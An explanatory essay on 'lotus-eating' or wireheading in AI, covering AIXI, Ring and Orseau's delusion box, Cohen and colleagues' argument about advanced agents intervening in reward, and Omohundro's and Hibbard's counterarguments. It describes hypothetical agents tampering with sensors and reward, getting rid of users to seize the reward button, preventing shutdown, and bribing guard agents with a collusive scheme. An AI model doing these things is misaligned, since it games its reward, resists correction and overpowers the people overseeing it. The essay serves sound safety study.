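# Lotus-eating in AI: why an optimizer might improve its own inputs instead of achieving its goal

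## What the claim says and where it comes from

In writing about artificial intelligence, lotus-eating is a failure in which an AI system improves its own inputs instead of achieving the goal its designers gave it. The system cannot observe its success directly. It relies on sensor readings or on a score that another process sends it, and either can improve while the task remains undone. If altering the sensors or the score takes less effort than doing the task, a system that picks whichever action scores best may alter them. Researchers usually call this wireheading or self-delusion. "Lotus-eating" is a rare name that comes from an internet forum.

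Around 2012 or 2013, the user nigerweiss posted *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about how software might work out what humans value by studying what they do. The naive method is to search for the simplest utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) that makes an idealized optimizer behave like a human. This fails, as nigerweiss points out, because the best-fitting function would include human mistakes along with human values. The post's suggested fix was to build every known cognitive bias into the optimizer, so that the biases would account for the mistakes and the function would capture only the values.

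The argument started because the post used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, as its example of a clean optimizer. One commenter objected that AIXI can optimize only functions of its sense data and cannot have a utility function over the world around it. Another suspected that people were using "utility function" loosely, for functions over sensory information, and cited a paper by Daniel Dewey on why such functions fall short. The remark about lotuses came next, as a guess at what the trouble was. Suppose the system can pay a large cost to optimize whatever you care about, or a "small cost to just optimize its own sense experiences". The commenter assumed it would prefer the second. In the *Odyssey*, the sailors who taste the lotus no longer want to go home, and Odysseus has to drag them back to the ships.

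The reply in the thread was short and rather impatient. Its point was that a machine built only to optimize its sense experiences will, once it runs, do that "at all times universally", whether or not doing so takes fewer resources.

The two comments disagree about what the system pursues. In the lotus comment, it might pursue either its intended goal or better inputs, and the difficulty of each influences which it chooses. This suggests that a designer could keep it at its work by making the shortcut hard enough. According to the reply, the system pursues only good inputs, and it does useful work only when that is the easiest way to get them. Making the shortcut harder would change what it does but not what it is after. The reply is correct about AIXI because of how AIXI is defined. It does not settle whether someone could build a machine with another sort of goal, or whether the methods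 engineers actually use produce machines that resemble AIXI in this respect. Most of the later literature is about those two questions.

### The agent loop

Both commenters had a standard picture of an agent in mind. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects their results to score, and it runs in a loop:

action → world → sensor → observation → score → next action

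Suppose a robot's job is to paint 100 panels blue. It moves a brush (the action), and a panel changes colour (the world). A camera (the sensor) turns the scene into an image (the observation), and a small program counts the blue panels in the image. The robot uses the image and the count to choose its next stroke. Every step in this loop is a physical process, in the camera, the wiring or the software, so a capable enough robot might be able to interfere with any step.

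Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making behaviour more likely when it is followed by a higher number, called the reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the classical setup, in which the agent perceives the reward on every round, either through a separate input channel or through a fixed calculation from the history of the interaction so far. Either way, the reward depends on the agent's inputs. The essay then defines a variant in which the agent does not perceive the reward and can only estimate it by running an experiment, which may be costly.

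AIXI has the classical loop in its purest form. *Response to*: *Universal agents and utility functions*, another LessWrong post, sets out the formula. Stripped of some notation, AIXI rates a plan by adding up, over every sequence of observations that might follow,

[ r(x_k) + … + r(x_m) ] × ξ(x_k … x_m)

x_k is the observation at the present step k, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The function r maps an observation to a reward. ξ is the probability of that sequence of observations, given the agent's history and the actions in the plan. To calculate it, AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, discards those that contradict its history, and gives each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more.

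The outside world appears in this formula only inside ξ, where each program is a hypothesis about the world, used to predict observations. The bracket, which holds everything AIXI counts as good, contains only observations. The post therefore concludes that AIXI, given the chance, would hack its input channel to observe only good things, instead of trying to make good things happen.

### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

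An input-based goal is fulfilled or not depending only on what the agent observes or the reward it gets. For a world-based goal, fulfilment depends on how things are outside the agent, whether or not the agent observes them. One way to tell them apart is to compare two worlds that differ on the outside but send the agent exactly the same observations. Both worlds must get the same score under an input-based goal, but their scores can differ under a world-based one. For example, painting the panels blue and holding a blue screen in front of the lens both fulfil the goal "make the camera image blue", but only painting the panels fulfils "make the panels blue".

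Both are utility functions in the loose sense, which is why the commenters under nigerweiss's post talked past one another. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on the foundations of preference, makes the same distinction. It argues that once utility is a function of worlds, an agent's preferences can depend on more than what it observes, and that this is incompatible with standard reinforcement learning "in a way that matters".

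A LessWrong user named Anja had proposed a version of AIXI whose utility function scores the entire history of actions and observations, instead of adding up rewards one observation at a time. The *Response to* post grants that this helps a little, because a function that covers actions can penalize those that look like attempts at wireheading. But the agent would still exploit any flaw in the list of penalized actions, so the list would have to be perfect, and the function still has no term for what is happening in the outside world.

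The post proposes defining the goal over the programs themselves. It replaces the sum of rewards with a function U(q, actions), where q is the program the world runs on. The program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent never observes, so U can give different scores to two programs that send identical observations. This makes the goal world-based by construction. The post claims that an agent of this kind is in no danger of wireheading.

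Anja was not persuaded. She answered in the comments that somebody still has to specify which environments contain a delusion box (a hypothetical device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent), and that this is the old problem in new words. The response was that AIXI already distinguishes such cases, because it considers both the program that does a thing and one that sends the same messages while doing something else in the background. That seems right, but the agent's predictions only distinguish the two programs. Whoever writes U must still give each one the correct score, and the formula doesn't help with that. A world-based goal is easy to define but may be very hard to specify for an actual machine.

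An agent with a world-based goal still depends on its sensors. The robot whose goal is blue panels learns about them through its camera, using the image as evidence about the panels themselves. To do this, it needs a model of the world in which the panels exist and have a colour even when no camera is pointed at them. If someone puts a blue screen in front of the lens, the robot may mistakenly conclude that the panels are blue and stop work. This is an ordinary mistake rather than lotus-eating, which an agent can do even when its beliefs about the panels are entirely accurate.

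### Sensors, rewards and the goal itself

Arguments about lotus-eating often go wrong because people use the same few words for several different acts. The painting robot could interfere with its loop in three places.

It could hold the blue screen in front of the camera. This is sensor tampering, which means changing what the sensors report without changing what they are supposed to measure. The counting program still counts correctly, but the image it receives is misleading.

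The robot could leave the camera alone and edit the counting program so that it returns an enormous number for any image. This is called reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes or delivers reward. The camera accurately shows bare panels, but the robot still receives the maximum reward.

The robot could also rewrite its own goal. Suppose its planning software has a rule that ranks possible futures by how many panels are blue, and the robot edits the rule so that red panels count as well. The camera still works and no reward signal has changed, but the robot now has a different goal, which it might pursue by actually painting panels red.

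Reward tampering and goal rewriting are easy to confuse because the code that computes the reward and the code that defines the goal may be on the same computer. Where the code is stored matters less than how the agent uses it. If the robot chooses actions by predicting what number the counting program will send, then that program is part of its environment, which it can alter like any other part, even if the program runs on a chip inside the robot. If the robot instead chooses by applying a rule to the futures it predicts, that rule is its goal. Whether an agent would ever have a reason to change such a rule is a separate question from whether it would take control of its reward signal.

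This confusion is greatest with the term "wireheading". The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and found places where the rats would work repeatedly to receive current. The word comes from Larry Niven's 1969 science fiction about people addicted to current from a wire in the brain. In AI, some writers use it for an agent that takes over an external reward channel, while others reserve it for an agent that modifies itself. Here it means that an agent gains reward by controlling the reward signal or its measurement instead of doing the task. This includes reward tampering, and sensor tampering when the reward depends on the sensor, but not goal rewriting.

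By that standard, Homer's lotus is a slightly awkward emblem. It removed the sailors' wish to go home rather than showing them a false picture of it, so its effect is closer to goal rewriting than to anything the commenter described. The comparison also doesn't fit the kind of machine in the impatient reply, which never had a goal like returning home to lose.

Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. It covers every way of scoring well that the designer did not intend, with or without tampering. Suppose the robot paints only the side of each panel that faces the camera. The image is accurate and the counting program is intact, so the robot has not tampered with anything, but the owner has 100 half-painted panels. The robot exploited the gap between what the designer measured and what the designer wanted. A second camera could close this gap, but an agent willing to interfere with cameras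 could cover that one too.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what difference the kind of goal makes. It adapts a blue-maximizing robot from an online discussion of reward hacking. All 100 panels start out bare, and each blue panel is worth one point. Painting them all takes effort worth 60 points. Holding a blue screen in front of the camera takes effort worth 1 point and fills the image, so the counting program registers 100 blue panels. One version of the robot has an input-based goal, scored from the camera image, and the other has a world-based goal, scored from the panels themselves.

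| Plan | Cost | Net score, goal about the camera image | Net score, goal about the panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint all 100 panels | 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Hold up the blue screen | 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot with the camera goal holds up the screen, because painting would score 59 points less by its own measure. The robot with the panel goal paints. For that robot, holding up the screen is worse than doing nothing, since it loses a point for effort and turns no panel blue. Both robots may have the same paint, the same camera and the same understanding of what a screen does. They can agree on all the facts and still act differently because they value different facts.

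The table also lets us compare the two forum comments. As in the lotus comment, the robot with the camera goal chooses the screen over the brush because of cost, and it would paint if the screen cost more than 60. But it would paint only for the sake of the image, because its score doesn't include the panels, whatever the costs are. That was the point of the reply. In the original comment, "whatever you care about" refers to something the owner cares about and the robot does not.

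Without the screen, the best plan for each robot is to paint all 100 panels, for a net score of 40. The robots then behave identically, so an observer can't tell which of the two goals a robot has, however long they watch it paint.

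## The view that an agent valuing its inputs will take control of them

Several theorists have argued that the robot with the camera goal will stop painting once it learns to choose its own images, and that most capable agents with input-based goals would do the same. Ring and Orseau gave the best-known formal version of this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave four kinds of idealized agent, all modeled on AIXI, a device for rewriting their own observations, and concluded that three of the four would use it.

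### The delusion box

The device is the delusion box, and it sits between the world and the agent. At each step the world produces a true observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

received observation = d(true observation)

Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program d for the box to run and an ordinary action sent to the world. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, so an agent that never reprograms it interacts with the world in the usual way. The world has no access to the program, so reprogramming the box changes only what the agent receives.

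For the painting robot, the box would be a screen over the lens that can show any image the robot specifies. Ring and Orseau treat the reward as part of the observation, so the box can also overwrite the reward, and so covers both sensor tampering and reward tampering. The box stands for any means a capable machine might find of altering the information that reaches it, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Ring and Orseau don't suppose that anybody will build the box itself, but they think a machine with a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings would probably find such a means.

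The agent doesn't know about the box in advance. Ring and Orseau's argument depends heavily on their assumption that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of the probability that a box exists has risen high enough.

### The agent that maximizes reward

Their Statement 1 is that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward, from 0 to 1, that it expects without using the box.

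Suppose the agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, the agent gets 1. If it doesn't, the program has no effect and the agent gets whatever the world happens to send, which the argument counts as 0 to be on the safe side. Using the box is therefore worth at least

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent earns r from honest work. If there is no box, the argument counts the highest reward possible, 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

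p × r + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r)

The agent is sure to use the box once the lowest value of using it is greater than the highest value of leaving it alone, that is, once p > 1 − p(1 − r). Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(2 − r) > 1, and so

p > 1/(2 − r)

| Average reward from honest work (r) | Calculation | Probability above which the agent uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
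| 0.5 | 1/1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1/1.1 | 0.91 |

The threshold rises because an agent that already earns a reward of 0.9 has only 0.1 to gain from faking, and would be risking a steady reward on a box that may not exist. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as honest work earns less than a perfect reward. An agent earning 0.9 might keep working when it is 80 percent sure of the box and switch when it is 95 percent sure. Rewarding honest work well delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, provided that evidence for the box keeps coming in.

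These thresholds are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point because the derivation favours honest work in two ways. It counts a failed attempt to use the box as worthless, and it gives honest work a perfect reward in any world without a box. If honest work instead yields a reward of r whether or not there is a box, using the box is better as soon as p is greater than r. For r = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.50. The threshold can fall further because every action has two parts, and an agent that understood this could program the box and keep painting in the same step. It would still receive r from painting if the box did not exist, so any probability above zero would be enough.

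Hibbard (2011) pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not only AIXI's. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will serve its utility function, would use the box too. A more careful reasoner with the same utility function reaches the same conclusion.

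*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents like these, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent trying to maximize reward. That seems right, but the argument assumes a reward maximizer, so it can't be used to show whether a particular trained system is one.

### The agent that seeks a goal

The second agent has a goal that it can reach only once, and it scores 1 when it does. The name "goal-seeking" could mislead, because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a condition on the agent's observations, which makes it an input-based goal like the first agent's. Unlike the first agent's goal, this one halves in value with each step of delay.

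Suppose the robot's goal is to receive three images in a row that show every panel blue. With the box, it can send itself those images in 3 steps, while painting the panels would take 10. Using the box is then worth at least p × 2^(−3), or p/8. Painting is worth at most 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, whether or not the world contains a box. The robot therefore uses the box if p/8 is greater than 1/1,024, which means p is greater than 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

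In general, if s is the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal and l is the length of the honest plan, the threshold is

p > 2^(s − l)

Each extra step in the honest plan halves the probability that the agent needs. If the honest plan is one step longer than the fake, the agent must be more than 50 percent sure of the box. At three steps longer it needs 12.5 percent, and at seven it needs the 0.8 percent in the example. If the two plans are equally long, the threshold is 100 percent and the box offers no advantage.

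In Ring and Orseau's argument, the reward-maximizing agent's formula has no term for effort. The goal-seeking agent's formula includes effort only by discounting longer plans, so the "small cost" in the original lotus comment corresponds to the number of steps saved. This measure is incomplete because it counts only time. The agent would rate a three-step fake that used up a city's electricity as highly as one that used none.

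### Why the prediction-seeker uses the box and the knowledge-seeker doesn't

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The easiest observations for it to predict are the ones it writes itself, and Statement 3 is that this agent also uses the box.

The argument is based on the number of mistakes the agent makes while learning. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, measured by their probability. An agent that initially gives a hypothesis probability ρ will therefore make roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes before settling on it. Suppose, for example, that the agent starts with a probability of 1 in 8 that its environment contains a delusion box of some kind, and 1 in a million for the exact environment it is in. It needs about 3 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box and about 20 to learn how its world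 works. It always learns that there is a box first, because the exact environment is only one of the many possible environments that contain one. The agent therefore finds the box while it is still making wrong predictions about the world. It programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and predicts perfectly from then on.

The knowledge-seeking agent has roughly the opposite preference. Its score depends on how many hypotheses about its environment it has ruled out by some distant future step, so it looks for observations it can't predict. The box's output doesn't help, because it comes from a program the agent supplied and reveals nothing about the world behind the box. With the numbers above, an agent that watched only its own program could reduce the total probability of its surviving hypotheses to 1 in 8 at best, while observing the world could reduce it towards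 1 in a million. Ring and Orseau conclude, in Statement 4, that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

They argue this for a version of the agent that has full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attaches two conditions: the agent must be unable to predict its environment, and the programs in the box must be unable to generate every observation at random with equal probability. Without the second condition, a box with a true source of random numbers could show the agent endless static, and every frame would surprise it.

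The knowledge-seeker is an exception to the general claim. Its score also depends on its history of actions and observations, yet it leaves the box alone. An input-based goal therefore produces lotus-eating only if the agent can satisfy it with observations of its own making. Most goals that people would give a machine as a reward or a target reading are like that. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized, whereas people want agents for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking robot, for example, would have no particular reason to paint panels.

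Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer perceive it. The reward maximizer can overwrite only its reward and leave its other inputs unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who, unlike a human one, can still reason and perceive the world. They therefore argue that, if something in its environment could alter its code, the agent would behave like one whose only aim is to survive.

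### How much Ring and Orseau proved

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems and proofs, although they say they give proofs where they can. Hibbard described the arguments as formally written but incomplete as proofs. He still accepted the problem, and proposed to solve it by defining utility over a learned model of the world.

The algebra is sound, but the assumption that p climbs high enough may not hold. An agent that explores its environment may well become nearly certain that there is a box, but such agents don't always keep exploring. Later in the same paper, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that cares only about its survival can permanently give up an action once it looks dangerous enough, even if the danger has since passed. A reward maximizer that was getting good reward without altering its inputs might similarly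 fail to look for a box. The statements therefore describe what an agent does once it knows enough, but leave open how soon, or whether, it will.

### The earlier argument about AIXI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, made an informal version of the argument about AIXI before Ring and Orseau wrote theirs. He reasoned from AIXI's formula, which assigns value only to its inputs. AIXI would rank a plan to take over the reward channel its operators hope to train it through above a plan to earn their approval, because they will sometimes withhold reward and controlling the channel would prevent that. In his example, AIXI gets rid of its users and takes control of the button they press to reward it.

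Hutter had considered the possibility in his 2005 book on AIXI and thought it less likely. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. But he expected AIXI to resist doing so because of the bad long-term consequences, which he thought was also why most people stay away from hard drugs.

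This reply depends on the hack being dangerous to the agent. Drugs ruin people because they damage the body and crowd out things people need to live. A machine that has captured its reward signal and can still see and plan has no such problem unless somebody tries to switch it off, and then it has a reason to stop them. The agents in statements 1 to 4 are immortal, so using the box poses no danger to them.

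### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In 2022 Hutter co-wrote *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. The paper, published in *AI Magazine*, supports the more pessimistic conclusion. Cohen explained the argument at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

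To set aside the usual worry that designers will reward the wrong thing, the argument starts with a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) whose display always shows exactly how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has no built-in knowledge of this setup and has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

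Two explanations fit everything the agent has experienced so far. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display. In the proximal model, the reward equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always been the same, so past data can't show which model is true. If the distal model is true, the agent should improve the world, but if the proximal model is true, it only needs to control what the camera sees.

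A capable agent that can't tell which model is true has a reason to test them. It can put a piece of paper with a number on it between the display and the camera. Suppose the display shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, because the camera feeds the program that delivers the reward. That rules out the distal model, and from then on the agent plans to control the camera's view.

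Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer needed only to learn that the delusion box existed. Cohen's agent starts with the plausible hypothesis that it earns reward by doing its job, and gives it up because of an experiment. The experiment has this effect only if the agent is trying to predict and maximize the reward it receives. An agent that took the number as a report about the world would conclude instead that the camera is a poor guide to the display when something blocks its view.

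Once the agent had settled on the proximal model, it would want to keep the signal high for as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter described what this might involve in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022). Some risk always remains that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling person will damage the camera, and the agent can always spend more energy reducing that risk. The podcast hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory to make the reward always read as 1. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the edit would be a good plan only if the agent also made sure nobody could interfere.

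### The assumptions and the objections to them

Cohen set out six assumptions on the podcast Hear This Idea. From the first four, he concluded that the agent would find out how its reward reaches it and have reason to take control of that process. The last two concern whether it could succeed.

Cohen assumes that a very capable agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what earns points in each game and then use what it has learned. The main objection is that a system can perform well without such hypotheses if training has simply shaped its behaviour. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks. Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training with reward need not produce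 an agent that seeks reward. Cohen replied that an agent that has to discover its goal as it goes must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about that goal, and that it can interfere with the observation. He also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that advanced agents would fail at certain tasks if they didn't test rival models of what leads to reinforcement. His point is most convincing for agents that meet new tasks after training, and much less so for systems that only repeat what they were trained to do.

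The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It will accept a small loss to learn something that improves many later decisions. The best objection comes from Cohen himself, who has designed an agent that doesn't meet this assumption and thinks such an agent could be safe. But he doesn't expect anyone to build one by accident, because he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning leads towards agents that do value information.

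Third, the agent must not regard the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal model before it has run any test. Cohen gives a chess program as an example where this condition fails. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the hypothesis that the program is running on a computer on planet Earth and receives reward when that computer registers a win, so the program would never use the more complicated one. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model takes little extra to represent.

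One of the hosts suggested teaching the agent the difference. During training, designers could put paper in front of the camera and press a button to signal that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that a slightly revised proximal model would fit the new data just as well, with reward equal to what the camera sees except when somebody presses the button. But each lesson makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and he thought it worth investigating whether enough of them could lead an agent to dismiss it. This seems to me the most vulnerable of the six assumptions, because designers can influence the details it depends on.

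The fourth assumption is that the agent would lose little reward by testing. A chess program with about 20 legal moves has no obvious way to run an experiment on its reward, but an agent acting in the world has many, and Cohen expects a brilliant one to find a test that sacrifices little reward. The objection is that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards would have to give up a large share of them to run the experiment. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave in the way he describes.

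Some invented numbers show how the agent's planning, its prior beliefs and the cost of a test work together. A test is worth running if

probability of the proximal model × gain per step if it is true × number of steps left > cost of the test

Suppose running the test means giving up one full reward, and control of the camera would raise the agent's reward by 0.1 per step. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000, it should run the test whenever it has more than 10,000 steps left. At a probability of 1 in a billion, it would need more than 10 billion steps. An agent with only five steps left should not run the test even if it is certain of the proximal model, because it would gain at most 0.5, half of what it gave up. A strong bias towards the distal model therefore protects much better against an agent with a short future than against one that plans for the very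 long term.

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could gain the power to secure its reward, which Cohen takes to mean taking over the world. One host objected that this is very hard, and that large, capable groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, and he doubted that a moderately advanced agent would attempt anything smaller, because people would turn it off at the first sign of trouble and it would lose its reward. If he is right, owners can learn very little about what a stronger agent would do from the honest behaviour of one too weak to take over.

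Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any winnable game. He finds this fairly obvious when the opponents are human. One objection is that humans could have advanced agents of their own on guard. Cohen replies that the guards would also take control of their rewards if they could, so the first agent only has to offer them a scheme that keeps everyone's reward at the maximum, and they would have no reason to refuse. When the host proposes a guard whose reward depends on thwarting the other agent, Cohen says he thinks such a contest would be unstable, because it would end as soon as either side gained an advantage. His reply about the offer works only if the guards are reward maximizers, since a guard with a goal about the world would have no use for a guaranteed reward.

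## The view that an agent with a goal about the world will refuse

Several theorists have argued that a capable agent with a goal about the world would refuse every form of tampering. An agent decides whether to make a change before the change takes effect, so it judges the change by its current goal. Suppose the robot whose goal is blue panels considers editing that goal so that bare panels count as blue. It predicts that the edited robot would give bare panels the highest rating and stop painting. Its current goal assigns no value to a future of bare panels, so the robot leaves the goal alone, even though the edited robot would rate the edit very highly.

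The same reasoning applies to the screen in front of the camera, because it doesn't turn any panels blue. The argument works only if the agent's goal is about the panels and the agent understands what the tampering would do. Most of the dispute is about how hard it is to build a machine that meets both conditions.

### The chess machine and the pill

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including protecting their own goals, unless something counteracts them. Its example is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it wins over its future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory, and the obvious shortcut is to raise the count without playing.

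If the machine's model of the world represents games and winning correctly, it can predict how it would do with a counter-raising routine. It would win no extra games, and probably fewer, because the routine takes time. Suppose it predicts 1,000 wins without the routine, and 500 wins and a count of a billion if it spends half its time on the counter. Its utility is the number of games it wins, so it compares 1,000 with 500 and ignores the count. Omohundro concluded that such a system would work hard to prevent the change.

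In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) considered what happens if the designer writes the goal carelessly. A chess machine told to "make this register as big as possible", where the register holds the number of wins, can achieve its goal better by incrementing the register directly than by playing. Like the two painting robots, the two chess machines differ only in what their goals refer to.

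In the talk, Omohundro allowed for three cases in which a system would change its goal. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. A very long function might take up so much storage that the system would benefit from deleting the unused parts. A system might also add a taste for revenge to its goals and show this to a rival to make its threats believable. He thought the first two cases unlikely and credited the third to Carl Shulman. None of them contradicts the argument, because in each case the change serves the system's present goal. But they show that a system that judges changes by its present goal won't necessarily keep that goal.

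In Yudkowsky's 2011 version, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he predicts that he would be more likely to kill them after taking the pill, so he refuses it. Yudkowsky took this to support a "folk theorem" that, in ordinary circumstances, rational agents modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility function. Yampolskiy quotes the argument at length in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a 2014 survey of wireheading in machines.

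A folk theorem is a claim that people in a field generally accept without a definitive published proof, and this view fits that description. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply about AI systems that change their values, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could not yet describe rigorously what a classical expected utility maximizer would do.

The pill is a case of goal rewriting. Daniel Dewey extended the argument to memory and sensors in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. An agent has no reason to plant false memories in its future self, because it judges the result by its current utility function. Sensor tampering is a little trickier, but Dewey answered that a properly designed utility function accounts for the sensors' reliability. If the agent tampers with them, its history will contain evidence of this, and the function will assign no value to the good readings that follow.

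This view depends heavily on the condition "properly designed". Dewey's function scores a history of interactions, so it has to detect from that history every way the agent might have interfered with a sensor. Anja's proposal for AIXI had the same problem.

### Why the argument doesn't restrain a reward maximizer

In the online discussion where the blue-maximizing robot appeared, one participant asked why a machine that hacks its reward would then bother to defend itself. The participant pointed out that it could also edit the part of itself that forms expectations, so that it predicted a 100 percent chance of survival and had no reason to defend itself. Another answered that the machine would use its current expectations to decide whether to make that edit, and would therefore predict that the edit makes survival no more likely.

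The same answer protects a utility maximizer's rule for ranking states of the world, but it doesn't protect a reward maximizer's reward. A utility maximizer can work out that if it changed its rule to always return the largest possible number, the world would probably go badly by its current rule. A reward maximizer has no such rule. It tries to get high numbers from a process outside itself, and it usually has to learn what makes that process send them. If it considers rewriting the process to always send the maximum, it predicts a very high reward, and nothing in its goal counts against the plan.

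In rough notation, the two agents choose as follows:

utility maximizer: the plan with the highest expected U(state of the world)

reward maximizer: the plan with the highest expected reward received

A utility maximizer applies the same utility function U to every plan it compares, however the plan would change the world, whereas a reward maximizer's plan can change the process that produces its reward.

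A reward maximizer also judges by its present goal, in a sense. It would refuse a pill that made it indifferent to reward, because it would expect to collect less reward after taking it. So it could protect its goal as firmly as Gandhi does and still take over its reward channel. The argument that an agent will leave its reward channel alone therefore requires both that the agent will preserve its goal and that the goal is about the world.

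The discussion also describes how a robot could rewrite itself by accident. Suppose the robot's model of the world doesn't represent the robot's own program as part of the robot. It notices that reward is high whenever a certain number in that program is large, so it edits the program to make the number large, without recognizing that it is changing itself. A utility maximizer with a decent world model would see that the number is correlated with good outcomes but doesn't cause them.

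*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction in a footnote, setting aside the reinforcement-learning agents of its day, which might wirehead, to discuss a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. Omohundro gave a reason to expect self-improving machines to end up as utility maximizers of some kind. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies, and economic theory shows that a fully consistent agent behaves as if it maximizes a utility function.

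*AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's thesis, tests this prediction on human beings. People are not expected utility maximizers, and they don't often try to become more rational. This weakens the claim that any intelligent system will develop in that direction, although people can't edit their own code. Even if Omohundro is right about consistency, that would not be enough to prevent lotus-eating, because the robot that wants a large number in its register is consistent.

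### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Omohundro's chess machine already has a model that represents games and winning correctly. Hibbard tried to show how an agent could have a goal about the world while still having to learn what the world is like. His agent calculates in two stages.

It begins by looking for the most probable explanation of its history. It considers programs that might be running its environment, including programs that involve chance, and selects one:

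model = the program q with the highest value of P(history | q) × 2^(−length of q)

P(history | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations the agent has received, given the actions it took. For example, if q outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 at each step, then the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor favours short programs, as AIXI does, but this agent keeps only the program with the highest product of the two factors. Hibbard points out that keeping only one program doesn't affect Ring and Orseau's arguments.

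The selected model has hidden states, which are quantities it uses to explain the observations, whether or not the agent can observe them directly. The agent calculates utility from these:

utility of a history = sum over all z of P(z | history, model) × u(history, z)

Here z is one sequence of hidden states that the model might have gone through, and u is the score for that sequence. If the painting robot's model assigns a 90 percent probability to a panel being blue, and a blue panel is worth one point, the panel contributes 0.9. The camera image can affect this number only by changing the probability that the panel is blue.

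The agent can't use the formula until it has a model. Hibbard therefore gives it a temporary utility function that rewards learning about the environment, and has it switch to the real one after a long training period.

### A worked example with the delusion box

One of Hibbard's two examples is simple enough to check by hand. It has a hidden switch that is either on or off. Every fourth step, the switch takes a random position, with equal odds of on and off, and it keeps that position for the next three steps. The agent has a sensor that shows the switch's position and a simple delusion box that can make the sensor show whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next position, scoring 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

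With the box off, the agent can see the switch. It guesses correctly on the three steps out of four when the switch stays put, and half the time on the step when chance sets it. Its average score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps the box on, it can no longer follow the switch, so it is right half the time, for an average of 0.5. By its own utility function, it does worse with the box on than with it off.

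If the designer had instead defined a correct guess as one that matches the sensor, the agent could guess anything, program the box to display its guess, and score 1 at every step.

| Plan | Average score, goal about the sensor reading | Average score, goal about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box off | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Keep the box on | 1 | 0.5 |

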